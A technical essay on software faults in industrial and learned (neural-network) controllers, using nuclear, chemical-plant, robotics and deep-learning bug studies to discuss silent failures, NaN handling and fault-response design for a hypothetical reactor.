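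Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and switched off. Neighbouring companies telephoned about the trouble, but the operators discounted the calls because their own system showed nothing wrong. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability council, NERC, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames decisions by people and organisations, such as the failure to trim trees. That is fair for the line failures, but the Task Force's modelling indicates that cutting off some customers around Cleveland before 15:41 would have kept the next important line in service. The operators had no reason to do that because they thought the grid was healthy.

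### Faults that came in with maintenance

A program that is correct when delivered can develop a fault later. NRC's *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993) is a warning to nuclear operators based on four such events.

At Indian Point 3 in New York, a vendor's technician reinstalled a hard drive in a backup system that starts feedwater pumps if the reactor fails to shut down normally. The plant had kept no controlled copy of the program, so the technician loaded his own copy and altered it until it would start. While altering it, he moved a 40-second delay to the wrong place, which would have prevented the pumps from starting automatically under certain conditions. He did not document the change, and nobody tested the logic adequately afterwards. The next routine test, almost six months later, revealed the error.

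At Salem 2 in New Jersey, an operator mistyped a command at a workstation whose switch was in the wrong position. The mistyped characters formed a valid command that needed further input, and the computer stopped updating the control room's alarm panels while it waited. After 90 minutes, an alarm printer recorded a change that the panels did not show. The program had no limit on how long it would wait, which is an ordinary programming mistake. Such a wait raises no exception because the program detects no error.

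The fault at FitzPatrick, also in New York, was in a check on sensor readings. Software averaged the temperatures in the torus, a ring-shaped pool of water beneath the reactor, and discarded readings that were far from the average. The limit should have been a deviation of 100 per cent, but the module for four of the fifteen sensors used 10 per cent. If one part of the pool had heated up, the program could have discarded correct readings and given an average that was too low. Technicians found the wrong setting while checking the system after a repair to some circuit cards. A learned controller could have the same problem if an engineer sets its filter for bad sensor readings too tightly, because the filter may reject correct readings during an upset.

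At Maine Yankee, a control system showed flashing trouble indications. A technician restarted the processor to clear them, and the restart disabled a backup means of shutting down the reactor. An engineer discovered this the next day.

An update can also disrupt a computer other than the one it is installed on. Krebs (2008) reported in the *Washington Post* that an engineer had updated a computer in the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, using software designed to synchronise data with a control system. When the business computer restarted, it forced a reset on the control side, and the reactor shut down automatically for 48 hours. *Software update takes out nuclear power plant* (2008), a blog's copy of the story, includes the company's explanation that its technicians knew the two networks could communicate but had not yet acted on this, and that the engineer who installed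 the update did not know it would cause a reset. The fault was expensive, but it left the plant in a safe state, unlike the fault at Turkey Point.

Investigators did not identify an unhandled exception as the root fault in any of these events. The way faults are reported may explain this more than the way the software is written. A stopped controller is easy to notice, and if the plant trips or the operators take over, they can restart the controller and write a maintenance note. The silent faults lasted 90 minutes at Salem, almost six months at Indian Point and three years at Turkey Point, until a test or a second instrument revealed them.

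### Accidents with no programming fault

Most of the serious chemical plant accidents in recent American investigations did not begin with a programming fault. On 4 June 2025, an ethane furnace exploded at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) put the damage at $95 million in its final report, *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (September 2026). Nobody was killed or seriously injured.

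*Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) describes an accident that began after workers had isolated a furnace for cleaning. They had closed two motor-operated valves between it and the rest of the process, where other furnaces were still making flammable gas. An engineer who had never done the job before then had to bring the furnace back into operation and opened a valve by mistake, which left both isolation valves open. Gas flowed backwards into the furnace and reached the lit pilot flames six minutes later. The safety system's screen showed three nearly identical valves whose tags differed only in the last digit, and it had no confirmation step.

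Shell had identified this backflow as a potentially fatal hazard and relied on eleven safeguards against it, all of which depended on people knowing and following the rules. The company that licensed the furnace design had supplied a control panel with engineered protection against backflow, but Shell had not set it up for this stage of the work.

According to the published findings, the software opened the valve that the engineer selected. An interlock that did not allow both valves to open while gas was present would have made a difference, whereas a proof that the program could never raise an exception would not. The interlock would have worked equally well against a faulty program that sent the same command. The CSB recommended an engineered control of this kind for all modes of furnace operation.

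The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) other recent investigations found similar causes. At Dow's plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, debris from work lights left inside a drum punctured a safety disc, and the explosions in July 2023 released more than 31,000 pounds of toxic ethylene oxide, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Issues New Incident Reports, Final Findings on PEMEX, Dow Chemical Releases*. At the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, workers opened the wrong pipe flange in 2024 and two of them died. An explosion at U.S. Steel's Clairton works in Pennsylvania killed two people, and the Board blamed an improvised procedure, a badly sited facility and poor safety management in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2026). Better control software would not obviously have prevented any of these accidents. But these are a handful of cases that the Board chose to investigate,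 so they cannot show what share of all plant accidents software causes.

### Would a fault in AI control software show up?

None of the accidents and faults above involved a learned controller, and under the reporting rules the public probably wouldn't hear of one that did. Chemical Processing counts 81 serious incidents, with 16 deaths and more than $4.5 billion in damage, in the four volumes of incident reports that the CSB has issued so far. Companies report these incidents under a rule on accidental releases. If the invented reactor's controller crashed and the SIS tripped the plant at 180 °C, nothing would escape, so there would be no release to report. A chemical plant with Turkey Point's defect could also have found it in a test and corrected it without telling anyone outside.

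Even when a company files a report, it may describe the cause in only a few words. *Shell Chemical Malfunction Report ECU Flaring VE* (Levin, 2026), from July 2026, lists several episodes in which the Monaca plant burned off gas in its flares. For one episode, it gives the cause as "Controls logic issue" and the remedy as "Controls logic was corrected". That description would fit a wrong threshold, a race condition or an unhandled exception equally well.

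The good record at Yokkaichi has a similar gap because it covers only the learned policy, not the software around it. Few plants use learned controllers, and faults that stop short of a release are seldom reported, so a clean public record would be weak evidence that such faults are rare. Nuclear operators work under a stricter reporting rule. When one pump failed to start during a test, Florida Power & Light had to explain the failure to the regulator in a public report that eventually ran to 23 pages.

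## Which faults are specific to learned controllers?

A learned controller can close a cooling valve at the wrong moment for two reasons. The code around the network may contain a mistake, such as a wrong unit, that gives the network a false temperature. Or the code may be correct, and the network may still compute a bad valve position from accurate measurements because its training did not cover the situation or rewarded the wrong behavior.

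A fault in the network itself raises no exception. A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products, passes the sums through simple functions, and repeats this for several layers. These operations give a number for any input. Suppose the invented reactor's network learned from data between 140 and 165 °C. It will compute a valve position at 178 °C just as it does at 150 °C, and nothing in the arithmetic marks either result as less trustworthy. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, point out that a network can deviate from what its developers expected even when the code has no bugs. Engineers then have no faulty line to correct, so they have to retrain the network or restrict what it can do.

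Mistakes in the training program are harder to classify. They are ordinary bugs, but the training program never runs in the plant. They affect the plant only through the controller's weights, so a reviewer who reads every line of the plant's software will not find them.

### From the thermometer to the valve

Once a second, the reactor's program reads the instruments, converts the signals to physical units, scales them for the network and runs the network. It then clamps the result to between 0 and 100 per cent and writes it to the valve. Each step has its own typical mistakes, most of which don't stop the program.

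The program may read an old value from its instruments. If the link to the thermometer stalls, many programs keep the last reading in memory, so the neural network continues to receive 150 °C while the reactor warms by 6 °C a minute. A check for impossible values misses this because 150 °C is a possible temperature. A timestamp would reveal the fault, provided the clock is right. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who tests robots, lists failure to reject stale data among the recurring problems his group found, along with clocks that jump or run backwards (Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*).

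A wrong unit conversion after a repair can affect a PID loop as well as a learned controller. Many plant thermometers send a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, which the program converts to degrees according to the instrument's range. With a range of 0 to 200 °C, a temperature of 150 °C gives 16 milliamperes. If a technician fits an instrument with a range of 0 to 300 °C, the same temperature gives 12 milliamperes, and a program still using the old range computes 100 °C. The network would probably respond by closing the cooling valve, and a PID loop would do the same.

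Scaling faults come closer to being specific to learned controllers. Networks learn better from numbers near zero, so the training program subtracts an average from each measurement and divides by a typical spread. The plant's program has to use the same constants. If engineers retrain the network with an average of 150 °C and a spread of 10 °C, but the plant's program still uses the old spread of 20 °C, the network receives 0.5 instead of 1.0 at 160 °C. In training, 0.5 stood for 155 °C, so the network cools for half the actual deviation. At 150 °C both versions give zero, so a test in steady operation at that temperature would not reveal the fault. Missing preprocessing, a category that includes missing scaling, was the most frequent single fault in the collection by Humbatova and colleagues, with 33 of 375 cases.

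If someone swaps the feed flow and the coolant flow in the network's list of inputs, and both normally lie between 1 and 5 litres a second, the values would not trigger an error. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues that a network had received image data with the dimensions in the wrong order. The program ran anyway, and the developer still did not understand how.

Engineers often train a network in one software framework and run it in another, using a converter to translate it. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) studied 200 closed bug reports about two converters to ONNX, a common exchange format for networks. In a third of the reported failures, the converted model behaved differently from the original. About three quarters of the defects were in the step that replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent.

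Saving a network to disk and loading it again can change its behavior. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, describe a fault in TensorFlow that affected a tiny network with four training examples. The network classified all four correctly before it was saved but only two after it was reloaded, and no error message appeared. An engineer could catch such a fault by replaying recorded measurements on the plant's computer and comparing the outputs with those from the training machine.

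That comparison has to run for long enough, because some faults appear only after several calls. PyTorch, another framework, has a compiler that makes networks faster by translating them into lower-level code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model with an internal counter that should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive calls. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the compiler had reused an outdated translation, so a test of only four calls would have missed the fault. If a controller carries a memory of past temperatures from one second to the next, that memory might stop updating in a similar way.

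Inference, the step of running the network, can also take too long. A single delay of two seconds hardly matters in the invented reactor, which warms by at most 0.2 °C in that time. But suppose inference takes 1.2 seconds, measurements arrive every second, and the program processes them in order. After an hour it has processed 3,000 of 3,600 readings, and its valve commands are based on data ten minutes old. That is twice as long as the reactor needs to reach its trip point without cooling. The program has raised no exception and is still sending commands regularly.

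A clamp on the final output may hide a mistake instead of catching it. Many networks output a fraction between 0 and 1. If the code does not multiply this by 100, a command for 60 per cent becomes 0.6 per cent, which is a legal valve position but almost shuts off the cooling.

A language model that proposes setpoints adds another step, because a program has to extract a number from the model's text. Suppose the model writes "In 5 minutes, raise the setpoint to 152 °C". A strict program that accepts only a number raises an exception. A program that takes the first number it finds gets 5, and if it then clamps the setpoint to a permitted range of 140 to 160 °C, it sends 140. The strict program is preferable, as long as somebody has written a handler for the exception.

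The text may also never arrive. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 929 bugs in five programs that load and run language models. About 65 per cent crashed the program and 4 per cent made it hang. Another 102 bugs produced bad text, including garbled characters, endless repetition, and answers that stopped too early or never stopped. One server crashed when asked for output in a prescribed format, the feature a plant programmer would use to prevent malformed answers. If the program that calls the model has no time limit, a hang can leave it waiting, like the alarm computer at Salem 2.

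### A coolant flow of zero

Earlier, the reactor's program divided the coolant flow by the feed flow. Suppose it also divides the feed flow by the coolant flow, as a rough measure of how much heat each litre of coolant has to carry away. The reactor has cooled to 148 °C, so the network closes the valve, and the coolant meter correctly reads zero. The feed is 2 litres a second, so in the next second the program divides 2 by 0.

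Plain Python raises an exception at this point. NumPy, the numerical library that much Python learning code uses, returns infinity and by default prints a warning that control room staff are unlikely to read. On ordinary processors, C returns infinity with no message. Scaling subtracts an average and divides by a spread, so the value stays infinite.

In the network's first layer, one neuron multiplies the scaled temperature, −0.2, by a weight of 0.8, and the scaled ratio by a weight of 0. Zero weights are fairly common, because engineers often remove unimportant connections from a network to make it smaller. With any ordinary number, the second product would be zero and the ratio would have no effect on this neuron. Infinity times zero has no defined value, however, so the sum is

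0.8 × (−0.2) + 0 × ∞ = −0.16 + NaN = NaN

Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the NaN spreads through the later layers until the valve position u is NaN. If the weight had been 0.3, the sum would have been infinite. Many networks use the function tanh to map numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and tanh would have turned the infinite sum into exactly 1, so the network would have produced an ordinary-looking valve position from an infinite input.

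The next step is the clamp. Python's `max` returns its first argument unless a later one is greater, and `min` returns its first unless a later one is smaller. Every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false, so if one argument is NaN, the result depends on the order of the arguments.

| Clamping code in Python | Result if u is 140 | Result if u is NaN |
|---|---|---|
| `min(max(u, 0), 100)` | 100 | NaN |
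| `min(100, max(0, u))` | 100 | 0, valve shut |
| `max(0, min(100, u))` | 100 | 100, valve fully open |

There are eight ways to write this clamp with one `min` and one `max`. They agree for every ordinary number, so a reviewer has little reason to prefer one to another. Given a NaN, however, two of them return NaN, three return 0 and three return 100.

If the clamp returns 100, the valve opens, coolant flows, and the next division works after about a second of unnecessary cooling. If the clamp returns 0, the valve stays shut, coolant flow stays at zero, and the program divides by zero again a second later, so the fault keeps repeating. The reactor warms from 148 °C by 0.1 °C per second and reaches the trip point after 320 seconds. By then the program has sent about 320 commands, all of them legal valve positions sent before the watchdog timed out.

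If the clamp returns NaN, the outcome depends on the code that writes to the valve, which often has to convert the command to a whole number. Python raises an exception when it tries to convert NaN. C does not define the result, but on many ARM processors, which are common in small industrial computers, it is zero, which shuts the valve again.

With a watchdog in place, an exception from plain Python at the first division would have been better, because the crash would have triggered the watchdog within seconds.

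An alarm in the same program may not help either. Some instrument drivers report a broken thermometer as NaN. The test "T > 180" is then false, and the alarm stays off. The test "not (T ≤ 180)" gives the same result for every ordinary number, but it is true for NaN and would sound the alarm. The reactor's SIS has its own thermometer, so a NaN in the controller does not reach it.

### Feeding bad values to robots

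Something similar has happened in robots, which are outside the process industries but also use loops of measurement and action. A team at Carnegie Mellon spent five years testing 17 robots, vehicles and robotics libraries with bad inputs. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) analyses more than 150 of the resulting bugs, from 11 projects. One robot compared its speed with a limit, but the comparison was always false when the speed was NaN, so the check never detected excess speed and the robot accelerated indefinitely.

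The team's tool intercepts messages between the parts of a running system and changes them. For example, it may replace the speed in all messages of one type, during a chosen period, with NaN, infinity or another value from a dictionary of awkward inputs. It lets other messages through unchanged so the robot keeps working. These normal messages matter because 74 of the 133 bugs that the team could classify in this respect appeared only with normal messages before or after the bad one. One vehicle ignored its speed limit only in reverse, because the code compared the negative speed directly with the limit.

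Most of the triggers were simple, and one bad value in one field was enough to cause 42 per cent of the bugs. Checks on individual values would have prevented 58 bugs, and checks for agreement between related values, such as an array's length and its stated size, would have prevented 40. Only 14 would have got past both. These figures probably overstate how well input checks work, because injecting bad inputs mostly finds bugs that bad inputs cause.

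Some bad values hang a program without raising an exception. One robot brought large angles back into the normal range by repeatedly subtracting a full turn, 2π. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers above about 134 million are at least 16 apart, so subtracting 6.28 from one of them returns the same number and the loop never ends. Hutchison and colleagues found this kind of hang with a large enough angle. In a plant, a watchdog would normally catch it if the loop blocks the code that reports to the watchdog.

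Developers sometimes dismiss such inputs as too far-fetched to address. The team reported that a certain input could send a robot's arm to an unbounded negative angle and into its own base, but the developers considered the input implausible. A few weeks later they accidentally triggered the bug on the real robot, seriously damaging an expensive tool at the end of its arm, and then they fixed it.

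About 69 per cent of the bugs in the 2018 analysis showed up as a crash or a hang, but for many of the systems the testers had no safety rules to check, so they could find only crashes and hangs. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) describes a ground vehicle with a written safety specification. Testers found 22 of its 27 bugs only by checking safety invariants, which are rules that must always hold, such as a speed limit. In four open-source systems, where the testers had to work out the rules from the documentation, the figure was 9 of 34. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the testers counted open-source bugs by a rougher method. Still, they suggest that testers find failures that cause no crash or hang mainly when the system has written safety rules.

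Some violations occurred with ordinary inputs. In ArduPilot, a drone control program, the speed along each horizontal axis stayed within the limit while the drone's combined horizontal speed exceeded it. For example, if the limit is 10 metres per second, a drone moving at 8 metres per second along each axis has a combined speed of 11.3. A reactor's control program could have the same kind of fault if it limits two feed streams separately but the hazard depends on their sum.

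A dictionary of awkward values will also miss faults that ordinary values trigger. In *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, Katz, Zizyte and colleagues (2020) started from a crash in the navigation software of a small rover and worked back to the outside inputs that could cause it. The software crashed when the product of two map coordinates was negative or very large, which happened when the rover was given a valid destination in a strip along the lower edge of the map. The team estimated that random testing would need about 60,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of hitting the strip. The researchers had switched on an unused part of the rover's software for the test, so owners of the standard rover could not have triggered the crash this way.

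### How many faults give no warning?

Bug counts from learning software are consistent with the robot tests, but they vary a good deal. Crashes were the most common fault in the language-model engines. Of 138 bug reports about the PyTorch compiler that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority, 41 per cent concerned silent errors, meaning wrong outputs without any warning, and about 42 per cent concerned crashes. These counts probably understate silent faults, because people report only the bugs they notice, and a wrong number is harder to notice than a crash.

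Li and colleagues then examined 116 confirmed silent bugs in the compiler, selected from 2,542 reports. Some appeared only with extreme or infinite inputs, so an infinity from a careless division could also trigger a fault in the compiler. Five existing automatic testing tools together detected only 33.8 per cent of the bugs on which the researchers tried them. A new tool designed around the patterns in the 116 bugs found 23 more, all confirmed by the developers of PyTorch, one of the most widely used pieces of learning software.

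Silent bugs are not always dangerous. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 1,168 closed reports about Keras, the part of TensorFlow that most users work with, and found 77 silent bugs that developers had reproduced. About 30 per cent were wrong calculations and 13 per cent involved saving and reloading. Another 20 per cent or so only displayed wrong information, such as a progress bar that filled the screen with equals signs.

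Most faults in learning projects may have nothing to do with learning. Humbatova and colleagues collected reports and corrections from projects that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch and checked a random sample of 100. They found that 97 were unrelated to the use of the learning framework, and most of those were generic programming bugs. Such faults matter as much for the safety of a plant as the ones related to the framework. The researchers wanted faults specific to deep learning, so they filtered out the generic ones. The 375 faults they gathered from 1,059 documents and interviews with 20 developers therefore show what learning adds to the usual programming mistakes, but give little indication of how common the two kinds are relative to each other.

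### Mistakes that end up in the weights

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, made the same exclusion. They examined 761 questions and bug reports about reinforcement learning with neural networks and were left with 27 faults of 11 types. In one type, missing exploration, the program never tries random actions during training, so it never discovers better ones. In another, the network's last layer uses the wrong function, such as one that can only produce numbers between 0 and 1 when the program needs a wider range. Nearly all of the 19 practitioners in a follow-up survey had met missing exploration, and most of those rated it both serious and hard to fix. A sample of 27 faults is too small to show reliably how common each type is, but the list is useful to anyone who reviews a training program.

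Data can also change on its way between the simulator and the training program. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) trained controllers on four simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, and deliberately corrupted the data passing between the two programs to test whether the faults could be detected. Some measurements were one step old, some rewards became zero, and some actions lost precision. None of this raised an error. Developers usually judge training by the learning curve, a graph of the reward over time. When up to 10 per cent of the values were wrong, a threshold on the improvement in reward caught at most one run in ten.

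Of 728 corrupted training runs that passed two checks on the learning curve, 723 produced controllers that scored no worse than three standard deviations below those from clean training. The training logs were less reliable. When every reward was set to zero, the log for the pendulum showed a score of 0, the best possible, but the controllers scored between −1,196 and −1,639. An engineer who chose a controller from that log would have picked one that could not do the task.

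Gou and Lu recommend a step ledger, in which the simulator and the training program each record every measurement, action and reward, and a third program compares the two records. In the experiments where they kept one, it caught all 585 corrupted runs, and on the pendulum it increased training time by a median of 3 per cent. The experiments used a single training algorithm on simple simulated tasks, so the finding that most corrupted controllers still worked may not hold for a chemical plant.

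A step ledger also cannot reveal a mistake inside the simulator. If the simulated cooling valve removes twice as much heat as the real one, both records agree, and the network learns to open the valve half as far as it should. The engineers at Yokkaichi could find such mistakes because they compared their model with the column's past operating data before they let it control a valve.

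## How should control software respond when something goes wrong?

The invented reactor's program will eventually read a flow of zero, receive an old temperature or compute a valve command of NaN. The reactor trips after five minutes without cooling, so engineers have to choose the responses before the plant starts. They have roughly seven options.

### Seven responses

The program can reject a bad input and wait for the next one. The reactor then goes without control for one second, which is harmless if the fault was a single corrupted message.

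When a reading fails, a program that needs a value every second can substitute one, such as the last good reading or an estimate from another instrument. The position of the feed valve, for example, gives a rough idea of the feed flow. The rest of the program cannot distinguish the substitute from a measurement unless the code marks it. If nobody counts the substitutions, a broken meter can stay in service for months.

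The program can also hold the cooling valve at its last position, for a time that depends on how wrong that position could be. Suppose the engineers accept a rise of 1 °C. If the valve could be shut when the fault occurs, the reactor could warm by 0.1 °C per second, so the limit is 10 seconds. If the program only holds positions that give at least half the necessary cooling, the reactor warms at most half as fast, and the limit is 20 seconds.

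A restart takes longer. If the program needs 20 seconds to start and the network then needs a minute of temperature readings, an uncooled reactor warms by 8 °C before the network resumes control, so something else has to operate the valve in the meantime. The engineers should also limit the number of restarts, because a program that receives the same input again will stop again, as the UK air traffic control system did.

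The program can hand over to a simpler controller, such as a PID loop, if the fault is not in a measurement that both use. It can also hand over to an operator. In the simulated accidents at Turkey Point, the slowest crew took 3 minutes 15 seconds to start the pumps by hand. An operator who took that long to restore the reactor's cooling would have to hear the alarm within 105 seconds of the cooling being lost, so a silent failure that went unnoticed for two minutes would leave too little time.

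The last response is to trip the reactor by shutting off the feed. The table gives one possible set of choices. Most of its time limits keep the temperature rise to about 1 °C before a better-informed controller or person takes over.

| Fault | Response | Time limit | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed reading missing or impossible | Substitute the last good reading | 10 seconds, then PID loop | The feed may really have changed |
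| Reactor thermometer frozen | Use the controller's other thermometers; if there are none, hold the valve | Hold for 10 seconds, then shut the feed | Another thermometer may sit in a cooler part of the vessel |
| Valve command is NaN | Reject it and hold the valve | 3 seconds, then PID loop | The valve may be shut at the time |
| Controller crashes or hangs | PID loop takes over; the controller restarts once | Watchdog acts after 10 seconds | The network resumes with a gap in its history |
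| Network falls behind its measurements | Discard old readings and use the newest | PID loop if the data are over 2 seconds old | The network may depend on the discarded readings |
| Cooling valve stuck | Alarm; an operator opens a bypass valve | 200 seconds, then shut the feed | The reactor may reach 170 °C first |
| Temperature reaches 180 °C | SIS trips the reactor | None | Unreacted feed stays in the vessel, and staff have to restart the plant |

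Every row except the last depends on the control software, or a watchdog near it, to detect the fault. A thermometer stuck at 150 °C but still sending fresh timestamps would get no response until the SIS tripped the reactor.

### Stopping or carrying on

Engineers disagree about whether a unit that may be faulty should keep sending "best-effort data", as the Ariane 5 inquiry recommended for sensors. In the opposite design, called fail-silent, a unit stops sending as soon as it detects that its output may be wrong.

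*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two fail-silent systems outside the process industries. On the Airbus A310, two different programs on separate processors compute the commands for the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for a set time, the system disconnects, and the crew can still fly and land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways also ran two programs in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the results differed.

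A faulty system can safely stop sending output if the aircraft can land without it or the train can wait at a red signal. Ariane 5 could neither fly without attitude data nor stop and wait, so a rough attitude reading would have been much better than none. The accident is still poor evidence against stopping output in general, because the failed unit sent diagnostic data instead.

One of the inquiry's recommendations, as listed by ESA, seems more useful for a plant. The inquiry advised engineers to confine exceptions to individual tasks where technically feasible, and to devise backups. Under that rule, only the rocket's alignment task would have stopped, and the rest of the unit would have kept measuring attitude.

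Best-effort data can also do harm. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes a case in HDFS, a file system that stores several copies of each block of data on different computers. One user's computer had faulty memory, so nearly every block it read looked corrupt, and it reported each copy as corrupt to the central server. The server accepted the reports without checking the copies and marked the blocks as permanently lost for all users. If the faulty computer had been fail-silent, only that computer would have lost access.

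The choice therefore depends on what the receiver can do without the data. Fail-silence is right for the reactor's learned controller, because a PID loop can replace it within seconds, provided the DCS detects the silence. A thermometer is harder to replace, so it is often better for it to keep sending its reading, marked as doubtful. With three thermometers, the program can use the middle value. If they read 150, 151 and 0 °C, it uses 150 °C and the broken thermometer does no damage. With two, it can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which one is wrong.

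Tripping at the first doubt is also unsafe as a default, because the plant then has to be restarted. The furnace at Monaca exploded while an engineer was bringing it back into operation, and the fired heater that nearly burnt was also starting up. Operators do unusual work during a restart, often with some protections out of use. If one restart in 10,000 leads to a serious accident, a controller that trips the hypothetical reactor needlessly once a month adds a risk of 12 in 10,000 a year, or about one in 830. A trip also does nothing about unreacted feed that has already built up in the vessel.

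### Handlers as a weak point

Programmers usually test the code for these responses less than the code for normal operation. To find out what happens when such code is wrong, Yuan and colleagues studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. The original fault might be a bug, broken hardware or a wrong setting.

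In 44 of the 48 failures that spread to everyone, the software detected a problem that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. Only a quarter of the other 150 failures involved bad error handling. This difference makes sense because the developers designed these systems to survive the loss of individual computers, so a fault usually spreads to everyone only when the error handling fails. The figures do not mean that most handlers are wrong, since the researchers could not count the errors that the systems handled correctly.

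Some programs ignored errors they should have handled. HBase splits a large table by removing the old part's record and creating two new ones. In one failure, an exception interrupted the split after the removal, and the handler only logged a message, so users lost their data. The developers fixed this by making the handler retry the split. Ignored errors like this caused a quarter of the catastrophic failures. A plant controller would have the same fault if its handler logged "feed flow missing" and left yesterday's value in memory.

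Other programs stopped when they should have carried on. In HDFS, each storage computer registers with a central server when it starts, and it was supposed to shut down if the two had incompatible software versions. But the handler caught every kind of exception and shut the computer down for all of them, so when a brief glitch in the central server raised a different exception, every storage computer shut down. This pattern accounted for 8 per cent of the catastrophic failures. In another failure, a cluster of 4,000 computers hung because the handler contained little more than a "TODO" comment.

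Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of the error handling could have caught 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures. In 35 per cent, the handler was empty or only logged the error, was unfinished, or shut the system down after catching an overly general exception. In another 23 per cent, any test that ran every line of the handler would have exposed the fault. About a third of the failures were hard to foresee, such as the one involving the computer with faulty memory.

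An ordinary test may never reach the handler. Of the 198 failures, 77 per cent occurred only after more than one event, usually in a particular order. The researchers recommend starting at the handler and working back to a test that triggers it. For the reactor, an engineer would list every handler in the program, raise its exception deliberately, and watch the valve on a simulator, without having to wait for a feed meter to fail at the right moment.

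### Rules for exceptions

Yuan and colleagues turned the three patterns into Aspirator, a program that reads compiled Java code and reports suspicious handlers. They ran it on nine systems, each of which took at most 15 seconds, and it found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, with 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 cases that the team reported. One developer, however, wrote that he failed to see "the reason to handle every exception".

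The results support three coding rules. A handler should catch only the exceptions its author had in mind, and it should never be empty. A handler that catches everything should not shut down a whole system. The last rule is consistent with Rockwell Automation's advice to engineers not to write a routine that clears every fault, because both avoid applying one action to problems nobody has thought about.

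A compiler alone can hardly enforce such rules. Java requires programmers to write a handler for many kinds of exception, and some write an empty one so the program will compile. When the researchers ran Aspirator on its own code, they found five empty handlers that they had written for that reason.

Programmers also ignore exceptions because they believe the exceptions cannot occur. One HBase programmer created a time range from a timestamp to the timestamp plus one, ignored the exception, and added the comment "Will never happen". If the timestamp is the largest number the format can hold, adding one wraps it round to a negative number. The range then ends before it starts, which raises the exception, and ignoring it could lose data. Ariane's engineers made a similar judgement about horizontal bias.

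Some coding standards for safety-critical software, such as the C++ rules for the F-35 fighter, forbid exceptions. One argument for a ban is that an exception can exit several functions at once, leaving their work half done, and that the time this takes is difficult to bound. Under a ban, each function returns a status code that its caller must check. This makes the path of an error visible in the program, but a programmer can forget the check. In the sample of catastrophic failures, the only error that developers had not checked at all was a status code in Redis, which is written in C. A ban is therefore most useful with a tool that rejects programs with unchecked status codes.

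Cassandra's developers instead let most exceptions pass up to the outermost functions and handled them there. Of the nine systems, Cassandra had the fewest bugs per handler, and only two of its 40 sampled failures were catastrophic. This approach can work well in a controller if the outermost handler first restores any half-updated memory and then starts one of the responses in the table.

### Handlers in AI-written code and robot models

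AI now writes much new code, and the error handling in that code appears to get little testing. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 sets of proposed code changes from five AI coding agents. Only about half of the proposals that changed code also changed tests. Error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested, with tests missing up to 86 per cent of it in Java and 81 per cent in Python. Untested handlers may be correct, but most of the mistakes that Yuan and colleagues found would go undetected in them.

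Research on learned controllers also gives little attention to fault responses. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) applied 149 criteria for industrial use to 324 models that control robot arms and similar machines. These models learn from large and varied data sets so that they can carry out many tasks. None met the criterion that the robot recognises faults and breakdowns in communication, tells the operator, and moves to a predefined safe state if necessary. None met a similar criterion on automated recovery and safe states, and two met one on autonomous fallbacks.

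These zeros probably overstate the problem. A language model judged every criterion from the published papers, and the researchers told it to answer no if the evidence was unclear. It missed 22.6 per cent of the criteria that an expert accepted when rating three of the surveyed models by hand. A paper about a new model may also leave out the safety equipment around the robot. The survey is better evidence that researchers seldom design and report such responses than that no robot has them. A company that built a plant controller from one of these models would have to add the missing responses itself.

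### Recovery blocks

In a recovery block, the program saves its state, runs its main routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state, runs an alternative routine and tests the new result. If every alternative fails, the program raises an exception, which a handler in the enclosing code must deal with.

In the reactor, the neural network would be the main routine and a PID calculation would be the alternative. The acceptance test might require the output to be a finite number between 0 and 100 that differs from the last valve position by no more than 10. Restoring the saved state solves the earlier problem of a half-finished update.

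The method depends on a good acceptance test. The network might move the valve from 60 to 0 per cent in steps of 10 while the reactor warms, and every step would pass the test. A better test would also reject any reduction in the valve opening when the temperature is above 155 °C and rising. Both routines have to finish within the one-second cycle. Restoring the program's memory also does not undo the valve's movement or the heating of the vessel.

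### Independently written versions

N-version programming runs several programs at once instead of keeping an alternative in reserve. Separate teams write them from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority result. If each of three versions fails with probability p on a given input, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together with probability

3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a thousand, the result is about three in a million. Unlike redundant meters, however, programs do not wear out at random, and programmers who work separately may still make the same mistake on the same difficult part of a problem.

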